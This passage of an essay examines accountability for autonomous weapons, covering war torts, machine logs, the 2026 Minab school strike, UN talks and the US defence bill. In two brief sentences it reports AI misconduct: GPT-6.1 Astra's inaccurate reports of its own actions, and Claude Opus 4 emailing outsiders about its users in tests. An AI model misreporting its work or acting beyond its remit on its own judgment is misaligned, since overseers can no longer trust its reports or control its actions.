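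If the decision to use the weapon was reasonable, however, nobody deserves blame when it kills civilians. A commander might choose a machine because it makes half as many mistakes as human crews, and it could still make a fatal one. Critics of Sparrow regard this as an accident, like a shell that a gust of wind carries into a house. Wars already include many such deaths, so a rule that someone must be to blame for each would forbid artillery too. Sparrow's argument is strongest for machines that choose among targets in ways their users don't understand, since an artillery officer at least knows how wind affects a shell.

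### Making states pay

In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the laws of war without anyone having the intent or recklessness that criminal law requires. A tort is a wrong that requires compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. She proposed treating these serious violations as "war torts", so that the state that used the weapon would have to compensate the victims.

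States have accepted a similar rule for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space is liable for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When the nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

Such a rule would be harder to apply in war. Most victims cannot sue a foreign state, and a state that is bombing a country has little wish to compensate its people. The amount victims receive can also depend on how powerful their government is. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the three dead, and later $28 million for the building. The families in Kunduz received far less for each death. Compensation also doesn't condemn anyone, so a rich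 state could keep carrying out careless strikes and simply pay the victims.

War torts give the state a financial reason to test its weapons and keep its maps up to date, even when no individual has committed a crime, but they do not satisfy the demand for someone to blame.

### Evidence from machine logs

Supporters of autonomy argue that mistakes are easier to explain when a machine makes them. Soldiers forget, and sometimes lie to protect themselves or their friends, while a machine can record every image it processed and every order it received. In the USS Vincennes case, investigators could correct the crew's account because the ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing.

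Logs may be hardest to recover from the weapons for which they matter most. An attack drone that explodes on its target destroys the logs it has stored. Transmitting them before impact would again expose the drone to jamming and tracing. A designer could have the drone send only its last image and the reason code for the attack, which takes less time but leaves investigators with less evidence.

A complete log may also fail to explain a decision. It can show that a recognition model gave a building an 83 percent chance of being a depot, without showing which features of the image led to that figure. A language model can write down its reasons, but they may be wrong, just as GPT-6.1 Astra's reports of its own actions sometimes were. Investigators can partly overcome this problem by running the same model on altered images, for example with the trucks removed, to see what changes its answer.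 They can repeat this thousands of times, which would be impractical with a human witness.

### Moral crumple zones

Another danger is that the wrong person takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the moral and legal blame, despite having had little control over the system. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers.

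In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its software detected her more than five seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

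An officer who has five seconds to approve each target can be unfairly blamed for the system's mistakes. Full autonomy would prevent this by removing the officer's job, but the blame could then fall on the commander who gave the order or the maintainer who installed the last update. Holding the commander responsible for everything may only shift the blame to another person who had little control over the system. It is fair to hold commanders responsible if they knew how the system tends to fail, had time to consider it, and could have chosen another weapon. An army that wants to hold its commanders responsible must therefore give them the system's test results, including the bad ones.

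### A clinic listed as a depot

Suppose a commander orders a fully autonomous system to destroy 500 enemy supply depots listed in an intelligence database. One of the buildings stopped being a depot three years ago and is now a clinic. The system compares the building with its stored outline, finds a match and fires.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | An audit had found about 2 percent of entries out of date, but not which ones | Have analysts recheck the list, or order the system to spare any building with signs of civilian use |
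| Developer | The system confirms a building's shape and location, not what people now use it for | Add a check for recent changes, or warn the army in writing |
| Tester | Every test used an accurate list | Put some false entries in the list and see whether the system caught them |
| State | It had cut the staff who update the database | Restore the staff, and compensate the victims |

Nobody knew that this building was a clinic, but the commander could expect about ten of the 500 entries to be wrong, and the others could have foreseen that some would be. The argument for a responsibility gap therefore fails in this case. Each person's blame depends on how easily they could have acted. A developer who warned the army in writing deserves much less blame than one who hid the weakness to win a contract.

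If each entry takes an hour, 50 analysts paid $100 an hour could have rechecked the list in ten hours for $50,000. If they found eight of the ten wrong entries, and the state would otherwise pay $1 million for each mistaken strike, the check would save $8 million. It would still pay for itself if the state owed only $10,000 per strike. The main drawback is therefore the ten-hour delay. A compensation rule will have little effect if the treasury pays and the commander has to deal with the delay.

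The delay might be unacceptable if the depots held missiles that the enemy was about to fire. The commander could then attack the recently verified depots first while analysts checked the others. Failing to consider this option would be hard to defend under the rule on precautions. Most courts would probably not treat this failure as a war crime unless the commander knew the risk was excessive and ignored it.

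A true gap in accountability arises only when everyone acted reasonably. Suppose the list was accurate, the testers had tried thousands of false entries, and the commander had excluded every known clinic. Medics then moved into an empty depot an hour before the strike, and the system mistook their covered stretchers for crates of ammunition. No one would be to blame, and the victims could be given only an explanation and compensation. Such cases will occur, but they should be much rarer than cases in which people failed to correct an old list.

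### The school at Minab

A real case from 2026 resembles the example of the clinic. On 28 February, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. No American targeting error this century had killed more children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the death toll at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

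The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. American databases still listed it as a military site, although satellite images showed a playground, walls between the school and the compound, and separate entrances. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

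The Pentagon had not published its investigation by October, so the public knows of its findings through officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises their account. The order for an overwhelming assault left less time to check targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff and said some personnel relied too heavily on AI, especially Palantir's Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

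These accounts do not establish that AI chose the school or decided to attack it. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said people kept final authority over targets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) quotes the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blames the people who failed to update a database and those who built a system fast enough "to make that failure lethal".

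The Minab strike was therefore not fully autonomous, and it is a poor example of a responsibility gap because several people could have prevented it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which each person's failure looks small but the combined result is terrible. The staff who used Maven seem to have assumed the software was checking the data, while its maker says this was the customer's job. Before a state removes more people from the process, it needs to make sure somebody has taken on each of their tasks.

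The case also offers an argument for automation, because software could compare every target on a list with recent satellite images and would not skip entries when a war began. A source told Bloomberg that, after the strike, Palantir built tools to flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. If they work, such tools might have found the playground in Minab.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and the finding is not binding. But a court that adopted the same reasoning could convict people who never intended to hit a school.

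The official explanation has been slow. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that an investigation began in March and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review. By October, officials said the main investigation had been nearly complete for months, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to people familiar with the matter. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was ongoing.

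### Oversight of intelligence

A mistaken or illegal intelligence operation may leave nothing that outsiders can see, whereas a mistaken strike leaves a crater and usually survivors who can talk to journalists. People rarely learn that an agency read their messages, and a government that receives a misleading assessment may never find out what evidence the agency discarded. Courts and legislators therefore depend heavily on insiders who are willing to talk.

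A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing, ideally to someone with legal authority to hear it. Ron Ridenhour, an American soldier who was not at My Lai, heard about the 1968 massacre from men who had been there, and his letters to Congress and the Pentagon led to an investigation. In January 2004, the reservist Joseph Darby gave military investigators photographs of guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. If machines had carried out these acts, no participant would have felt guilty enough to tell a friend.

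Witnesses are also valuable when an official inquiry reaches a conclusion that favors those in command. The Army's report on Port Shuaiba concluded that commanders had made "every effort" to protect the soldiers. WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*, an Associated Press story, describes sworn statements in the same report from soldiers who had tried and failed to get a counter-drone system. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the attack, sent a complaint to Congress's armed services committees in November. A planning system might have logged the refused requests, but someone would still have had to bring them to Congress's attention.

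Whistleblowers are an unreliable safeguard because most insiders keep quiet and some who come forward are wrong. Inspectors and legislators could rely more on records. For its 2014 report on the CIA's interrogation programme, the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed more than six million pages of CIA documents and conducted no interviews of its own. Former CIA officials called the lack of interviews a serious flaw because they had no chance to explain the documents. The CIA had also destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations in 2005, so the committee could not see some of the best evidence.

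An autonomous system could make the destruction of records easier to detect. Whenever it acts, it could calculate a digital fingerprint of its record of the action, a short code that changes if the record is altered, and send it to an independent inspector. The code would not reveal any secrets, but the inspector would notice if the agency later edited or deleted the record. The agency could still fail to record something, so inspectors would also need to test whether the logs were complete.

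Inspectors could also examine a random sample of a system's actions, which is a good substitute for whistleblowers when misconduct is common but a poor one when it is rare and serious. Suppose a system takes 100,000 actions in a year and an inspector checks 300 of them. If 1 percent of the actions are unlawful, the inspector has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent are unlawful, the chance falls to 26 percent. If an official ran just ten searches to spy on a political rival, the chance of finding any of them is about 3 percent. A single employee who saw one of those searches could tell the inspector where to look.

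To find rare abuses, inspectors could have software search all 100,000 records for suspicious patterns, such as queries about judges or journalists. They could also keep a copy of each version of the system and rerun important decisions on the original data. Both methods need computing power and technical staff that legislative committees seldom have. The inspectors would also become insiders, so the state would have to protect their copies as carefully as the originals.

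A more speculative idea is to have the system itself report wrongdoing. In 2025 Anthropic said that in some tests that encouraged its Claude Opus 4 model to take initiative, the model had emailed outsiders about apparent misconduct by the people it was working for. An intelligence agency could not accept a system that sends secrets to newspapers on its own judgment. The agency could build one that alerts only an inspector with the right clearance, but the inspector would have to deal with false alarms.

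### Accountability and security

Even a state that cares only about its own security has reasons to want accountability, the simplest being that it helps the state find and correct mistakes. Suppose a flaw causes one mistaken strike in every 200. A force that carries out 2,000 strikes without investigating should expect ten mistaken ones. If it investigates the first and fixes the flaw 400 strikes later, it should expect about three. Each of the seven mistakes it avoids would also have wasted ammunition on a building of no military value and missed the real target.

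People who expect to lose their jobs over a mistake have a reason to hide it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise those who promptly report an unintentional violation. An army could run a similar programme for failures of autonomous systems, with exceptions for crimes and deliberate concealment. It would then learn about near misses that might otherwise go unreported because nobody was harmed.

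A machine has no reason of its own to hide its mistakes, but its commander and manufacturer do, and they may control the logs. Autonomy therefore makes mistakes easier to find only if someone else can read the logs.

Allies may also withdraw their help. In June 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed a weapons factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 people. The Dutch public did not learn of its country's role until 2019. In 2025 an official commission concluded that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American intelligence when it chose the target. An ally with that experience will probably want to know more before acting on a target list produced by an American machine.

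In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be complicit in American strikes that it considered illegal. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the report false. If it was true, the United States lost useful intelligence because of an ally's legal objections.

Distrust doesn't always have such effects. A country that fears invasion may accept help from an ally whose weapons sometimes hit the wrong building. Openness also has risks, because if a state publishes why a system failed, an opponent can learn how to make it fail again. The state can reduce this risk by showing the technical details only to cleared inspectors and allies, but hiding the mistake itself from victims is harder to justify.

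### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026.

The conference told a group of governmental experts to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The group must also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", according to Anews, but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

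*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules immediately. The United States was among those that opposed a mandate for these negotiations, and Russia reportedly opposed it too. Both have long argued that existing law is adequate. Because the convention works by consensus, a few governments can block what most others want.

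The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted what it called a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a ban on weapons that target people, and on those that people cannot meaningfully control. A ban on unpredictable weapons would reduce the responsibility gap by removing weapons whose behaviour nobody can foresee, but it would not settle who is responsible when a permitted weapon fails.

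Campaigners have suggested taking the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. Supportive governments got around the convention's consensus rule in a similar way by negotiating separate treaties on land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them might still influence their allies, but it would not bind the countries with the most advanced systems.

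### The US defence bill

The US Congress may act sooner. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would require the Pentagon to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

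The draft would also forbid using AI or autonomous technology to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would essentially ban lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase from Directive 3000.09. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer think it would effectively override President Trump's order to update that directive, because the Pentagon could not change its policy to remove a requirement that Congress had made law.

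The record-keeping rules would do the most for accountability, since investigators could not otherwise reconstruct what a machine did. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" is less helpful because it requires somebody to be responsible without specifying who or for what. If Congress makes commanders answer for machines they could not understand or stop, those commanders will take the blame for failures they could not prevent, a problem known as a "moral crumple zone."

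It is also unclear whether the draft would permit full autonomy. A strict reading would rule out a drone that has lost its radio link, because it cannot receive an order to stop. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The committee adopted parts of Senator Mark Kelly's separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which is similarly ambiguous. Under that bill, the ability to supervise or stop a system guarantees human responsibility only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that its drone's design makes intervention inappropriate. The bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, on which the committee largely relied, is firmer. Its text, published in June (U.S. Senate, 2026), requires operators to keep a means of deactivating systems that behave illegally or in unintended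 ways.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that the systems work against adversaries who adapt. Congress would be giving the office this additional testing while it had far fewer people to do it, and the Pentagon's own request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the Pentagon must tell congressional committees within 30 days when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons or waives the reviews the directive requires. It must also report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These rules help legislators ask questions before a mistake happens, but they don't require the Pentagon to explain any particular strike.

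Both chambers also want to force the release of the Minab report. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing the investigation. The Pentagon could delay the release indefinitely by saying the investigation was still going on, so a fixed date would work better.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its own version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That version calls for updates to the policy on autonomous weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*). In mid-November negotiators were still working on a final text, which Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle together with defence spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

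The effect on intelligence systems would depend on which agency runs them. The bills by Kelly and by Coons and Reed both cover any "artificial intelligence capability" of the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency (NSA). The CIA is outside the department, so the new rules might not apply to an invasion-warning system there, even though they would apply to an identical one at the NSA.
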